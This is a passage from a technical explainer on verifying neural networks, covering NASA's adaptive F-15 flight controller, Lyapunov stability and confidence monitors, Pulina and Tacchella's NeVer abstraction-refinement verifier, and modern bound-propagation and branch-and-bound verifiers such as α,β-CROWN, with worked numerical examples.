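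Filling in the gaps quickly increases the number of points to check. With ten values for each variable, a network with four inputs has 10,000 grid points, and adding the values halfway between neighbours raises the number to 130,321. With seven inputs, it rises from 10 million to 894 million. A violation can still lie between the new points.

A network that learns in flight needs a different kind of analysis, because its weights might oscillate or grow without limit. Mackall and colleagues recommend checking stability with a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number V to each state of the system. V must be zero at the desired state, positive everywhere else, and grow without limit with distance from the desired state. If every learning step also reduces V, the system moves towards the desired state.

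The dynamic cell structure has a learning rule simple enough to check by hand. For each input v, it moves the nearest neuron, at position w, by a fraction ε of the distance towards v. If the same input keeps arriving, the error e = w − v becomes (1 − ε)e after one step. With V = e², the change in V is

(1 − ε)²e² − e² = −ε(2 − ε)e².

This is negative for any nonzero error if ε is between 0 and 2. At ε = 0.1, V falls by 19% per step. At ε = 2.5, the error changes sign and its magnitude grows by 50% at each step, so learning does not converge.

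The proof assumes that the input stays the same, which it rarely does in flight. It also shows only that the neuron approaches v. If v comes from a faulty sensor, stable learning will bring the network to the wrong value. Engineers must therefore check that an adaptive controller is stable, but they also need evidence that it learns the correct behavior.

### What the 2010 survey found

Schumann and Liu's collection opens with a survey by Schumann, Gupta and Liu of neural networks in high-assurance systems. The survey covers aircraft, cars, power plants, chemical engineering and medicine, with applications such as detecting misfires in diesel engines and estimating the temperature of turbine blades. The publisher promises advice on passing demanding verification tests, but several later chapters are mainly about designing controllers, for example for a submarine in shallow water or a fuel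 cell.

The survey identifies two main ways neural networks differ from the software that existing assurance methods were built for. Reviewers cannot trace a network's behaviour to individual requirements, and a network that keeps learning can change after it has passed its tests. The work the survey cites on possible remedies includes Lyapunov analysis, estimating a network's confidence, and moving part of certification to run time.

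### Measuring confidence during flight

A monitor can address the second gap by checking the network as it changes. In 2005, Gupta, Guenther and colleagues described a confidence tool for the second version of the F-15 controller. In that version, the network learns from the difference between the aircraft's desired and actual motion and adds a correction to the control signal. The tool treats the weights as uncertain and calculates a confidence interval for the correction.

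This network's output is a weighted sum, y = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + …, where the values bᵢ depend on the current inputs. If C is the covariance matrix of the weights, which describes how uncertain they are and how their errors are correlated, the variance of y is bᵀCb. Suppose two independent weights have standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2, and that b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 3. The variance is 0.01 + 9 × 0.04 = 0.37, so if the errors are normally distributed, the 95% interval extends about 1.2 on either side of y. Halving both standard deviations would halve the width of the interval.

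Gupta and colleagues tested the tool in simulated flight at 20,000 feet and Mach 0.75. The interval was narrow at first. Then a canard, a small control surface in front of the wing, failed. When the pilot moved the stick, the effects of the failure became apparent and the interval widened sharply. It was much narrower during later commands, as the network adapted.

This is useful evidence that the network is still learning, and a monitor could use it to limit the network's influence. It gives no warning of a failure that has not yet affected the aircraft's motion. A narrow interval also does not guarantee safe flight, since a correction with a narrow interval could still make the aircraft harder to fly.

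### What happened in the air

*Design and Flight Test of an Intelligent Flight Control System* (Smith, Barhorst and Urnes, 2010) describes how the programme validated the controller's stability and handling, and which verification problems remained. The detailed results are in a 2007 NASA report that the chapter cites, *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, who wrote the report, tested whether the network helped pilots cope with a simulated failure.

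The control system froze the left stabilator, one of the two movable tail surfaces that provide most of the aircraft's pitch and roll control. With one side frozen, moving the stick forward or back made the aircraft roll faster than it pitched. Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling from 1 (excellent) to 10 (loss of control). With no failure, both gave a 2 for holding position precisely. Their ratings for the same task with the failure were:

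| Frozen position | Pilot | Network off | Network on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal setting | A | 5, later 3 | 3 |
| Normal setting | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2° away | A | 3 | 2 |
| 2° away | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4° away | A | 3 | 3 |
| 4° away | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

The network brought no consistent improvement. It made the aircraft respond more quickly in pitch, and in one case it reduced the unwanted roll by about 30%. But in the two flights that pilot B rated 7, the aircraft tended to rock from side to side as the pilot tried to correct it. Two pilots are too few for firm conclusions, and practice affected the ratings too. Pilot A's rating improved from 5 to 3 with the network switched off, apparently because the pilot had learned to fly the damaged aircraft.

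Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the rocking to the interaction of several weights. One weight fed the aircraft's roll into its pitch control. In a model of one of the two flights, strengthening another weight from −0.15 to its limit of −0.5 restored a normal roll response. The network had not made this change because its designers had set it to ignore small errors, so that it would not adapt constantly. They had set the threshold at 120% of the errors seen in fairly aggressive simulated manoeuvres, and the roll errors stayed below it even while the aircraft was rocking.

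The learning rule worked as its designers had specified, but the specification was wrong for this situation. A proof that the weights stay within limits would not have revealed the problem, which arose from the network, the aircraft and the pilot reacting to each other. But the limits and independent safety monitors let NASA run the experiment without relying on the network to behave well.

### Kurd and Kelly's safety criteria

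Much of the NASA guidance tells engineers which activities to carry out. In 2003, Kurd and Kelly, in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, started from what the finished network must do. They wanted a safety case, a reasoned argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. For a network, they proposed four criteria:

- It computes the desired function, or a part of that function in which engineers have dealt with all the hazards.
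- Its behaviour is predictable and repeatable, so further learning does not spoil a response that was already correct.
- It tolerates faulty inputs, for example by detecting and suppressing them.
- It does not produce hazardous outputs.

Kurd and Kelly distinguished product-based arguments, which rely on evidence about the network itself, from process-based arguments, which rely on how developers built it. A record that specialists reviewed the training data, for instance, is evidence about the process. Such a review may make a fault less likely, but it does not show that the network can never produce a particular output. Kurd and Kelly also considered tests alone insufficient and asked for analysis of the network's internal structure. They reported that the lack of convincing safety arguments at the time confined networks in safety-critical systems to advisory roles.

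The repeatability criterion is particularly hard to meet for a network that learns in flight. The F-15's dynamic cell structure weakens old connections and moves neurons as new data arrive, so its output for an earlier input can change. A confidence interval may reveal uncertainty after such a change but cannot prevent the change. Kurd and Kelly suggested allowing learning during development and forbidding it in service, and acknowledged that such restrictions could reduce performance. Their later paper, *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems* (Kurd and Kelly, 2007), presents a constrained network whose behaviour engineers can describe in meaningful expressions, to make analytical arguments possible.

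Kurd and Kelly's criterion about hazardous outputs translates directly into a verification query, with the hazardous outputs as Q. They had no general method for answering such a query, and they left engineers to decide which outputs are hazardous.

### What lasted, and how it reached AI safety

The advice on managing development has stayed the most relevant, because any developer of a critical network still has to specify its training data, keep test data separate, control versions of the weights and check that the right weights reach the machine. Pullum's later handbook article, *Verification and Validation of Systems in Which AI is a Key Element*, keeps the general definitions of verification and validation and treats the AI as a subsystem that engineers must check together with its interfaces. Work on the safety-case approach has also continued at York, Kurd and Kelly's university, with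 *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* by Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi (2025).

Several of the technical methods depend on features of the F-15 networks. The rule-extraction algorithm needs neurons that represent positions in the input space, which ReLU neurons do not. Stability analysis of learning does not apply to networks whose weights stay fixed in service, such as the ACAS Xu networks. The confidence calculation is simple when the output is a weighted sum of a few terms, but a full covariance matrix for the roughly 13,000 weights of one ACAS Xu network would have 169 million entries. For a billion weights it would have 10¹⁸, so larger networks need cruder approximations.

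Networks that learn in service remained difficult to certify. Well after the F-15 flights, an FAA report based on studies by NASA and Honeywell was still examining which software assurance requirements should apply to adaptive systems.

The two books entered the AI safety literature through one sentence in a 2015 research agenda, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), the document behind an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures. On verification, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark cite Taylor's book, Schumann and Liu's book and a 2010 paper by Pulina and Tacchella as examples of work on verifying neural network applications. They add that much remains to be done before anyone can be highly confident that a learning agent will come to satisfy its design criteria in realistic conditions.

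That sentence groups different kinds of evidence. The NASA programme dealt with a system that learned in use, but it relied largely on tests, monitors and pilots' judgements, and its proofs were mainly about whether learning was stable. Pulina and Tacchella's program could prove limits on a network's outputs for every input in a given set, but only once the weights were fixed after training.

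## The first abstraction-refinement verifier, by Pulina and Tacchella (2010)

Pulina and Tacchella took the abstraction-refinement loop from model checking and applied it to trained networks. They describe their program, NeVer, in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (Pulina and Tacchella, 2010). To their knowledge, nobody had formally verified a learned function before. NeVer checks only whether the output stays between two fixed limits, l and h, for every input within given ranges. These limits might be the furthest reach of an industrial robot or the largest dose of a drug.

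### Enclosing the sigmoid in boxes

The networks have one hidden layer, and each hidden neuron applies the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1:

σ(r) = 1/(1 + e^(−r)).

This is the best-known sigmoid. The output is a weighted sum of the hidden neurons' values plus a constant, so σ is the only non-linear step. NeVer replaces the curve with boxes because σ, unlike a ReLU, has no straight pieces that a solver for linear constraints could use, and because no algorithm can settle every question about formulas that contain such functions.

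The curve σ is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1/4, so it rises by at most p/4 over any interval of width p. NeVer cuts the input axis at the multiples of p. Over the piece that starts at kp, it draws a box from σ(kp) up to σ(kp) + p/4. A single box from 0 to p/4 covers the whole left tail, where σ is below p/4, and another from 1 − p/4 to 1 covers the right tail, where σ is above 1 − p/4. For p = 0.5, the tails begin at about −1.95 and 1.95.

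For a single neuron with inputs from 0 up to 1, one box of width 1 and two boxes of width 0.5 compare as follows. (An input of exactly 1 would already belong to the next box.)

| Width p | Inputs | Box | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.5 to 0.731 |
| 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.625 | 0.5 to 0.622 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.622 to 0.747 | 0.622 to 0.731 |

The highest possible output hardly changes, from 0.75 to 0.747. But each box is now only 0.125 high instead of 0.25, so the abstraction says twice as much about the output at any particular input. This matters as soon as two neurons share an input. Take

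ν(x) = σ(x) − σ(x − 0.5), for 0 ≤ x < 1,

with the requirement that ν(x) never exceeds 0.3. The true maximum is about 0.124, at x = 0.25. With boxes of width 1, an x below 0.5 allows the first neuron to reach 0.75 and the second to fall to σ(−1), about 0.269, so the difference could be 0.481 and the proof fails. With boxes of width 0.5, the difference is at most 0.247 for every x, and the proof succeeds.

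The proof also holds for the real network because every box contains its part of the curve. NeVer combines the boxes with interval arithmetic, which adds the lower ends and the upper ends separately and swaps them when a weight is negative. The resulting interval always contains the true output.

### The loop, and why refinement is "triggered"

NeVer works in five steps:

1. Train a network and choose a starting width p.
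2. Replace every sigmoid with boxes of width p.
3. Ask the constraint solver HySAT for inputs at which the abstract output can leave the limits. If there are none, the network is safe.
4. Otherwise, take the midpoint of the input region that HySAT returns and run the real network on it. If the output breaks the limits, the network is unsafe.
5. If it does not, treat the counterexample as spurious, divide p by a fixed number r greater than 1, and return to step 2.

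HySAT belongs to a family of solvers that Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues (2015) describe in *Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*. These solvers keep an interval for every variable and narrow it wherever a constraint allows. When they can't narrow the intervals any further, they split one in two and examine each part. In the example above, HySAT would look for a difference greater than 0.3. It would assume that x is below 0.5, find that the boxes allow a difference of at most 0.247, and discard that case.

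Splitting is essential here. Suppose a program worked out each neuron's range over all inputs and then subtracted. The first neuron can approach 0.731 and the second can be as low as 0.378, so by this calculation the difference could be almost 0.354, which is above the limit of 0.3. Smaller boxes would not help, because the calculation does not account for both neurons receiving the same x.

Pulina and Tacchella call their method counterexample-*triggered* abstraction refinement, because a spurious counterexample causes a refinement but does not determine where it happens. In the example, the wide boxes fail only for x below 0.5. From 0.5 upwards they already limit the difference well enough, to 0.25. NeVer still narrows the boxes everywhere, for every neuron. The model-checking method of Clarke and colleagues would use the counterexample to decide which part of the abstraction to split.

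The midpoint test in step 4 can miss a violation elsewhere in the region, but NeVer remains sound because it then refines the abstraction and searches again. The same applies if the solver returns a region that contains no solution, which Scheibler and colleagues say can happen with solvers of this family. However, the loop may never end. If a network's highest output exactly equals the limit, the boxes overestimate that output at every width, so NeVer keeps finding spurious counterexamples.

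### The robot arm

Pulina and Tacchella tested NeVer on a network that predicts the position of a robot arm's tip along one axis from the angles of its six joints. The arm was a PUMA 500, a common industrial model. The network had three hidden neurons, and training it on 141 examples from a simulator took 0.64 seconds. In every example the tip was within 0.35 metres of the centre, which Pulina and Tacchella considered the safe range, so they required the network never to predict a position outside it.

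By the usual standards it was a good network. When they repeatedly left out one example, trained on the rest and predicted the missing one, the root-mean-square error was 2.4 centimetres and the largest error 12.3. They then ran NeVer with several limits, starting from p = 0.5 and dividing by 1.1 at each refinement:

| Limits (metres) | Result | Passes through the loop | Total time (seconds) | Time in HySAT (seconds) |
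|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.350 | unsafe | 8 | 1.95 | 1.01 |
| ±0.450 | unsafe | 9 | 3.15 | 2.10 |
| ±0.550 | unsafe | 12 | 6.87 | 5.66 |
| ±0.575 | safe | 11 | 6.16 | 4.99 |
| ±0.600 | safe | 1 | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| ±0.650 | safe | 1 | 0.80 | 0.13 |

The tightest limits that NeVer could prove were 64% wider than the desired ones. The network itself caused the gap, not loose boxes, because each "unsafe" in the table rests on an actual input that breaks the limits. At another input, found as a spurious counterexample to ±0.575, the network predicted 0.484 metres where the simulator gave 0.17. This 31-centimetre error is more than twice the largest in the leave-one-out test.

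Verification was hardest near the border between safe and unsafe. The proof for ±0.6 succeeded with the first set of boxes, while the proof for ±0.575 needed ten refinements, which reduced p to about 0.19.

Starting with very small boxes would avoid most refinements, but it makes the solver's problem much larger. For the easy limits of ±0.65, Pulina and Tacchella measured:

| Width p | Variables | Clauses | HySAT time |
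|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 599 | 2,501 | 0.13 seconds |
| 0.05 | 5,273 | 29,322 | 30 seconds |
| 0.005 | 50,774 | 443,400 | 27 hours |

All three runs proved the same statement about the same three hidden neurons. This is a strong reason to start with a coarse abstraction and to use guided refinement, which would add detail only where it is needed for the proof.

### Repairing the network

A slightly less precise version of the network would break the limits at a spurious counterexample. Pulina and Tacchella suspected that the real network was often weak at these inputs too, and that they would make good training examples. They took the first spurious counterexample from the ±0.575 run, used the simulator to find the correct position, added this example to the training set and trained a new network. For comparison, they trained ten other networks, each with a randomly chosen input added instead.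 Then they repeated the experiment, starting from the enlarged training set.

| Round | Limits proved after adding a counterexample | Limits proved after adding a random input |
|---|---|---|
| First | ±0.400 | ±0.47 to ±0.60 |
| Second | ±0.355 | ±0.40 to ±0.56 |

Two well-chosen examples brought the proved limits from ±0.575 almost to the target of ±0.35. If counterexamples were no better than random inputs, the network trained on a counterexample would come first out of eleven in both rounds only about once in 121 attempts. So the effect is probably real for this arm, though Pulina and Tacchella had no theoretical explanation for it. They also found that adding an example sometimes made the provable limits worse, so a developer has to verify the network again after every repair.

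There is often no simulator, because people tend to use networks when they do not know the true function. The automatic version of the repair therefore uses the network's own output as the correct answer, and retrains the network inside the loop each time a spurious counterexample appears. It proved limits of ±0.45 in three passes and 3.11 seconds, but found ±0.425 unsafe. Repair without refinement also reached ±0.45, but needed 36 passes and 59 seconds. By then the added examples equaled about a quarter of the original training set, and Pulina and Tacchella warned of a high risk of overfitting, in which a network matches its training examples closely but performs badly on other inputs.

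More basically, the automatic version can train the network on its own errors. At the input where the network predicted 0.484 metres and the true value was 0.17, it would add 0.484 to the training set as the correct answer. Staying within tight limits also doesn't show that a repaired network is accurate, because a network that always predicts zero stays within any limits that include zero.

### Four objections

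A 2016 blog post, *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”*, welcomed the method but raised four objections. The first was that the experiment was very small, with three hidden neurons and 141 examples, when a beginner's exercise at the time might use hundreds of neurons and 60,000 images. Scaling up is hardest for the repair step, because it retrains the network repeatedly and large networks can take days or weeks to train. Verification alone needs no retraining, but Katz and colleagues report that Pulina and Tacchella managed at most 20 hidden nodes, while each ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons.

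The property is also dull, according to the blog post, because a developer who needs an output between l and h can clamp it, replacing any value above h with h and any value below l with l. A clamp is easier and more reliable than a proof when the range is the only requirement, but it does not make the prediction correct. It would turn 0.484 metres into 0.35, which is still 18 centimetres from the truth and no longer looks suspicious. Guaranteed ranges are also useful as steps in larger proofs. *Output Range Analysis for Deep Feedforward Neural Networks* uses them to calculate where a machine controlled by a network can go over time, which requires knowing the range that the network really produces.

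Another complaint was that nobody needs a network for this task, because simple geometry gives the position of the arm's tip from its joint angles. The application is indeed artificial, but Pulina and Tacchella needed a known answer to measure the 31-centimetre error and to carry out the first version of the repair. Their follow-up study used a harder function, which predicts the forces and torques inside an arm from the positions and speeds of its joints, accounting for gravity and inertia.

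The last objection was that limits on a number make sense for a network that predicts a quantity, but it was unclear what "safe" would mean for one that classifies images. Part of the answer is that a classifier usually picks the class with the highest score, and the difference between two scores is a number that can be limited too. For example, a verifier could check that the "pedestrian" score minus the "shadow" score stays above zero on a whole set of inputs. With a linear output layer, this difference is again a weighted sum of the hidden neurons' outputs, so NeVer's boxes would apply to it unchanged.

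Choosing the set of inputs is harder, because no simple range of pixel values contains all pictures of pedestrians and nothing else. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, defined safety as robustness around a single data point and searched for violations layer by layer. In *Thoughts on “Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks”* (2016), the same blogger was pleased that this worked for much larger networks, but saw a serious limitation in that each answer applies only to one input and its surroundings.

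### Local safety and the comparison of solvers

Pulina and Tacchella had already moved towards properties of this kind. The follow-up study considers local safety, which roughly requires that an input close to a training example produce an output close to that example's output. Guidotti, Pandolfo and Pulina (2023), in *Leveraging Satisfiability Modulo Theory Solvers for Verification of Neural Networks*, state a similar property exactly, as the form of robustness that limits how far the output values move. For a chosen input x̂ with output ŷ, and for every x,

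if ‖x − x̂‖∞ ≤ ε, then ‖ν(x) − ŷ‖∞ < δ.

A clamp cannot enforce this, because the permitted range differs from one x̂ to the next.

Proofs of local safety don't cover inputs far from the chosen points, and when inputs have several dimensions, most are far from all of those points. If a developer of the robot-arm network proved local safety around all 141 training examples, in neighbourhoods that each span a tenth of every joint's range, each neighbourhood would fill a millionth of the six-dimensional input space. Together they would fill at most 0.014%. The proof of the ±0.575 limits is much weaker at any one point, but it covers the whole space.

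HySAT is one of many satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, programs that decide whether any values satisfy a logical combination of arithmetic constraints. In their follow-up study, Pulina and Tacchella (2012) mainly compared the leading SMT solvers on constraints from their networks, which they regarded as an outstanding challenge for them. Faster solvers alone did not remove the difficulty. iSAT3, a successor to HySAT, accepts the exponential function directly and so needs no boxes. Scheibler and colleagues used it on a sigmoid network that balances a pole on a moving cart, but even after adding special operations for the network and the cart, they could analyse only short stretches of time.

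Guidotti and colleagues repeated the comparison more than ten years later, with four newer solvers and networks trained on 185 hours of sensor recordings from an electric motor. The solvers that support smooth functions still had only a limited ability to verify networks that use them.

*NeVer2*, by Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2024), describes Pulina and Tacchella's own successor program, which uses a different method and handles both ReLU and sigmoid networks. Its algorithms for ReLU networks pass sets of possible values through the network one layer at a time, as Demarchi (2023) explains in *Experimenting with Constraint Programming Techniques in Artificial Intelligence*. The user can calculate these sets exactly, over-approximate them, or mix the two.

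## Bounding a network's outputs and splitting into cases

A verifier that passes sets of values through a network has to represent each set with some shape. Simple shapes are quick to compute but include many values the network can never produce. Today's strongest verifiers start with a simple shape, calculate guaranteed bounds on the output, and split the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. In the abstraction-refinement loop, the bounds are the abstraction and each split is a refinement.

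The small network N(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), for −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, is enough to compare the methods. Neuron 1 computes ReLU(x), and neuron 2 computes ReLU(x − 0.5). The property to prove is N(x) ≤ 0.6, and the true maximum is 0.5.

### Intervals, zonotopes and star sets

Bound propagation computes bounds on each layer from those of the layer before. Its simplest form gives every neuron an interval. If the values of one layer lie between the vectors l and u, the inputs to the next layer's neurons lie between

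W⁺l + W⁻u + b and W⁺u + W⁻l + b,

where W⁺ contains the positive weights, W⁻ the negative ones, and b the biases. ReLU then replaces any negative end of an interval by zero.

In the small network, neuron 1 receives values from −1 to 1 and outputs 0 to 1. Neuron 2 receives values from −1.5 to 0.5 and outputs 0 to 0.5. These intervals bound the difference by 1 − 0 = 1, and the proof fails because, as in the earlier sigmoid example, intervals do not record that both neurons' inputs depend on the same x.

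A zonotope keeps part of that connection. It expresses every value as a constant plus multiples of shared variables that range from −1 to 1, so weights and sums cause no loss. An unstable ReLU, whose input z can be anywhere from a negative l to a positive u, becomes a sloping strip:

sz + m + me, with s = u/(u − l) and m = −sl/2,

where e is a new variable between −1 and 1. Neuron 1 becomes 0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25e₁, and neuron 2 becomes 0.25x + 0.0625 + 0.1875e₂. When the verifier subtracts them, half of the x term cancels, and the result is at most 0.875. According to Kaulen and colleagues, two entrants in the 2025 competition, CORA and PyRAT, rely on zonotopes.

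Star sets are more precise. Demarchi and Guidotti (2022), in *Counter-Example Guided Abstract Refinement for Verification of Neural Networks*, define a star set as all points c + Vα for which the variables α satisfy a list of linear inequalities, Cα ≤ d. Weights and biases change only c and V. For an unstable ReLU, an exact analysis cuts the set in two where z = 0. An approximate analysis keeps one set and adds a variable y for the neuron's output, with three inequalities:

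y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

These describe the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), which contains the graph of ReLU between l and u. In the small network, the triangles allow the largest output at x = 0.5, where neuron 1 can reach 0.75 and neuron 2 can be 0, so the bound is 0.75.

Finding this maximum means solving a linear program, which is to maximize a linear function under linear inequalities. A large network needs two linear programs per neuron to find l and u, and each triangle makes the later programs bigger. *Geometric Path Enumeration Methods for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (Bak, 2020) computes zonotope bounds first to avoid many of these programs.

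### Linear bounds

DeepPoly and CROWN avoid linear programs by keeping only two lines for each unstable neuron. The upper line is the top edge of the triangle, u(z − l)/(u − l). The lower line is λz, where λ can be any number from 0 to 1 because λz then never exceeds ReLU(z).

To bound the output from above, the verifier works backwards from the output layer. It replaces a neuron by its upper line where its coefficient is positive and by its lower line where the coefficient is negative, and repeats this for each earlier layer until only the network's input remains. The result is a linear function a·x + c. If the inputs form a box with centre x̂ and half-widths ε, the maximum of that function is

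a·x̂ + |a|·ε + c,

where |a| contains the absolute values of the coefficients. For the small network, the calculation gives

N(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 − λ(x − 0.5) = (0.5 − λ)x + 0.5 + 0.5λ.

With λ = 0 the bound is 1, no better than the interval bound, and with λ = 1 it is 1.5. At λ = 0.5 the x terms cancel, so the bound is 0.75 for every x, which is the best bound this method can give.

The star set also gave 0.75. The bounds match because, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proved in *Beta-CROWN*, the best choice of slopes gives the same bound as the linear program over the triangles if the ranges of the hidden neurons stay fixed. Linear bounds can therefore be as precise as the linear program while using only matrix arithmetic, which graphics processors (GPUs) do quickly.

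### Splitting

Since no slope brings the bound below 0.75, the verifier has to consider cases. It can split on the sign of x, which decides whether neuron 1 is on or off:

- If x ≤ 0, neuron 1 outputs 0. Subtracting neuron 2 can only lower the result, so N(x) ≤ 0.
- If x ≥ 0, neuron 1 outputs x. With λ = 1 for neuron 2, N(x) ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

Both bounds are below 0.6, so the property holds. The best slope for neuron 2 was 0.5 before the split but is 0 in one case and 1 in the other, so a verifier benefits from choosing slopes again after each split.

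| Method | Upper bound on N |
|---|---|
| Intervals | 1 |
| Zonotope | 0.875 |
| Star set with triangles | 0.75 |
| Linear bounds, λ = 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Linear bounds after splitting on the sign of x | 0 and 0.5 |

Proving the property with intervals requires splitting the input range into at least five pieces, or ten if the program always cuts pieces in half. Better bounds take more computation per case but reduce the number of cases.

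The general procedure, branch and bound, has four steps:

1. Compute a bound on the output for the current case.
2. If the bound proves the property, close the case.
3. Otherwise, run the real network on a likely counterexample. If it violates the property, stop.
4. If it does not, choose an unstable neuron, split the case into one with the neuron on and one with it off, and return to step 1 for both.

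Once a case has no unstable neurons left, the network is linear there and the verifier can find its exact maximum. The procedure is therefore complete in exact arithmetic, but with n unstable neurons it may have to examine 2ⁿ cases. It is practical only because a tight enough bound high in the tree of cases lets the verifier skip every case below it.

### Exact solvers

Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues tested on the ACAS Xu networks, delays splitting for as long as possible. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, by treating a ReLU's input z and output y as separate variables that at first don't have to satisfy y = max(0, z).

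For the small network, the solver looks for an output above 0.6. It might start from x = 0, y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 0, which satisfies the linear constraints although ReLU(0) is not 1. Changing x to 1 repairs neuron 1 but breaks neuron 2, because ReLU(0.5) is not 0. Setting y₂ to 0.5 repairs neuron 2, but then the output is only 0.5. When the solver has repaired the same neuron a set number of times, it splits that neuron into its two cases. Many neurons never reach that limit and don't have to be split. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, also postpones case splits.

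Mixed-integer programming states all the cases at once. It gives each unstable neuron a binary variable d, which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ud, y ≤ z − l(1 − d).

With d = 0 the constraints force y to be 0, and with d = 1 they force y to equal z. If d could take any value from 0 to 1, they would describe exactly the triangle from the star sets. A mixed-integer solver starts with this looser problem, which gives an upper bound of 0.75 for the small network, and then branches on the binary variables until it reaches the true maximum of 0.5. This is another form of branch and bound that uses linear programs to compute the bounds.

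The encoding works best when l and u are tight, because a neuron whose range does not include zero needs no binary variable. α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2025 competition, uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks and gets the ranges from its own linear bounds. General solvers scale poorly to larger networks. In a comparison by Wang and colleagues, a mixed-integer verifier failed to settle 68 of 100 robustness properties of a network that classifies small CIFAR-10 photographs, with an hour allowed for each property.

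### How α,β-CROWN handles a split

The α in the verifier's name stands for the adjustable slopes, written λ above. The verifier uses gradient ascent to find slopes that tighten the bound. It can stop at any time, because every slope from 0 to 1 gives a sound bound.

The β deals with a weakness of linear bounds, which is that they have no direct way to use the fact that a hidden neuron is on or off. Suppose the verifier splits the small network on neuron 2 instead of neuron 1, and keeps the original range of −1 to 1 for neuron 1. If neuron 2 is off, then x ≤ 0.5. Plain linear bounds ignore this and give N(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2, which can be as high as 1. But 0.5 − x is never negative in this case, so adding any non-negative multiple of it keeps the bound valid:

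N(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 + β(0.5 − x).

At β = 0.5 the right-hand side is 0.75 for every x, so the multiplier β has lowered the bound from 1 to 0.75, which is still too high. The case with neuron 2 on also gives 0.75, so splitting on neuron 2 has achieved nothing overall, whereas splitting on neuron 1 proved the property straight away.

Multipliers also help detect impossible cases. Neuron 1 cannot be off while neuron 2 is on, since that would require x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0.5. With multipliers β₁ and β₂ = β₁ + 1 for these two constraints, the upper bound on the output becomes −β₁/2. This bound falls without limit as β₁ grows, so the case contains no inputs. Wang and colleagues point out that branch and bound with plain CROWN cannot detect such cases and so needs a slow linear-programming solver to be complete.

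On the CIFAR-10 network mentioned above, an older verifier that solved linear programs took an average of 2,368 seconds per property and examined about 1,000 branches, or one every 2.3 seconds. With its best splitting rule, the new method took 118 seconds and examined about 208,000 branches, or almost 1,800 a second. Timeouts fell from 36% to 3%. The older verifier's results come from its developers' own machines, and GPUs account for part of the difference, but the comparison shows why verifiers now tend to compute many quick bounds rather than a few careful ones.

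### Cutting planes and clipping

Triangles treat each neuron separately, so they allow combinations that the network can never produce. A cutting plane is an extra inequality that rules out some of these combinations. One source is the search itself. If the verifier has proved the property for every input that turns neurons 1 and 3 on and neuron 2 off, it can add

d₁ + (1 − d₂) + d₃ ≤ 2,

which excludes that combination from every other branch. The component of α,β-CROWN that learns such cuts is called BICCOS. In Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, it raised the number of verified properties on one set of image networks from 20 to 25, out of at most 29.

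Clip-and-Verify, the newest component in the 2025 entry, tightens the ranges of hidden neurons. Verifiers usually compute these ranges only once, because repeating the full calculation for every case takes too long. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, it takes ten seconds per case. Clip-and-Verify instead uses the constraints from a split to remove part of the input set, then re-evaluates the stored linear bounds on what remains, which takes 0.3 seconds.

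This makes the previously unhelpful split on neuron 2 work. If neuron 2 is off, x lies between −1 and 0.5. The upper line for neuron 1 is then (x + 1)/3, which is at most 0.5, so this case is verified. If neuron 2 is on, x is at least 0.5, so neuron 1 is also on and the output is exactly 0.5.

With several inputs, Clip-and-Verify offers two levels of precision. Suppose two inputs each range from 0 to 1 and a split requires x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.5. *Relaxed clipping* shrinks each input's range to 0 to 0.5, which still allows x₁ + x₂ to reach 1. *Complete clipping* keeps the constraint itself, so it finds the correct maximum of 0.5 for x₁ + x₂. It gives each constraint a multiplier and optimizes the multipliers one at a time. Zhou and colleagues measured 0.0028 seconds per round for complete clipping, compared with 2.47 seconds for a commercial linear-programming solver of similar accuracy.

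The output bound can supply constraints too. With λ = 0, the bound (x + 1)/2 is too weak to prove the small network's property for all inputs, but it does prove it for every x up to 0.2. The verifier can discard those inputs. On the rest, neuron 1 is always on and the bound falls to 0.5, so the proof needs no split.

Zhou and colleagues compared the number of cases on three benchmarks where the verifier splits the input range. One consists of networks for stable control and another of networks used in computer systems:

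| Benchmark | Cases, no clipping | Cases, relaxed | Cases, complete | Time, relaxed | Time, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable control | 142 million | 66 million | 5.3 million | 98 s | 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million | 2.6 million | 1.5 million | 150 s | 169 s |
| Computer systems | 4.4 million | 2.3 million | 2.1 million | 1,166 s | 2,846 s |

Complete clipping always examined the fewest cases, but it was slower than relaxed clipping on two of the three benchmarks because each case took longer. Across all three, clipping verified only one more property than α,β-CROWN without it. Clipping helped more on harder problems. For a controller that stabilizes a simulated drone, the verifier without clipping had not finished after three days. Relaxed clipping took 58 hours and complete clipping took 22, after more than a billion cases.

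### Choosing where to split

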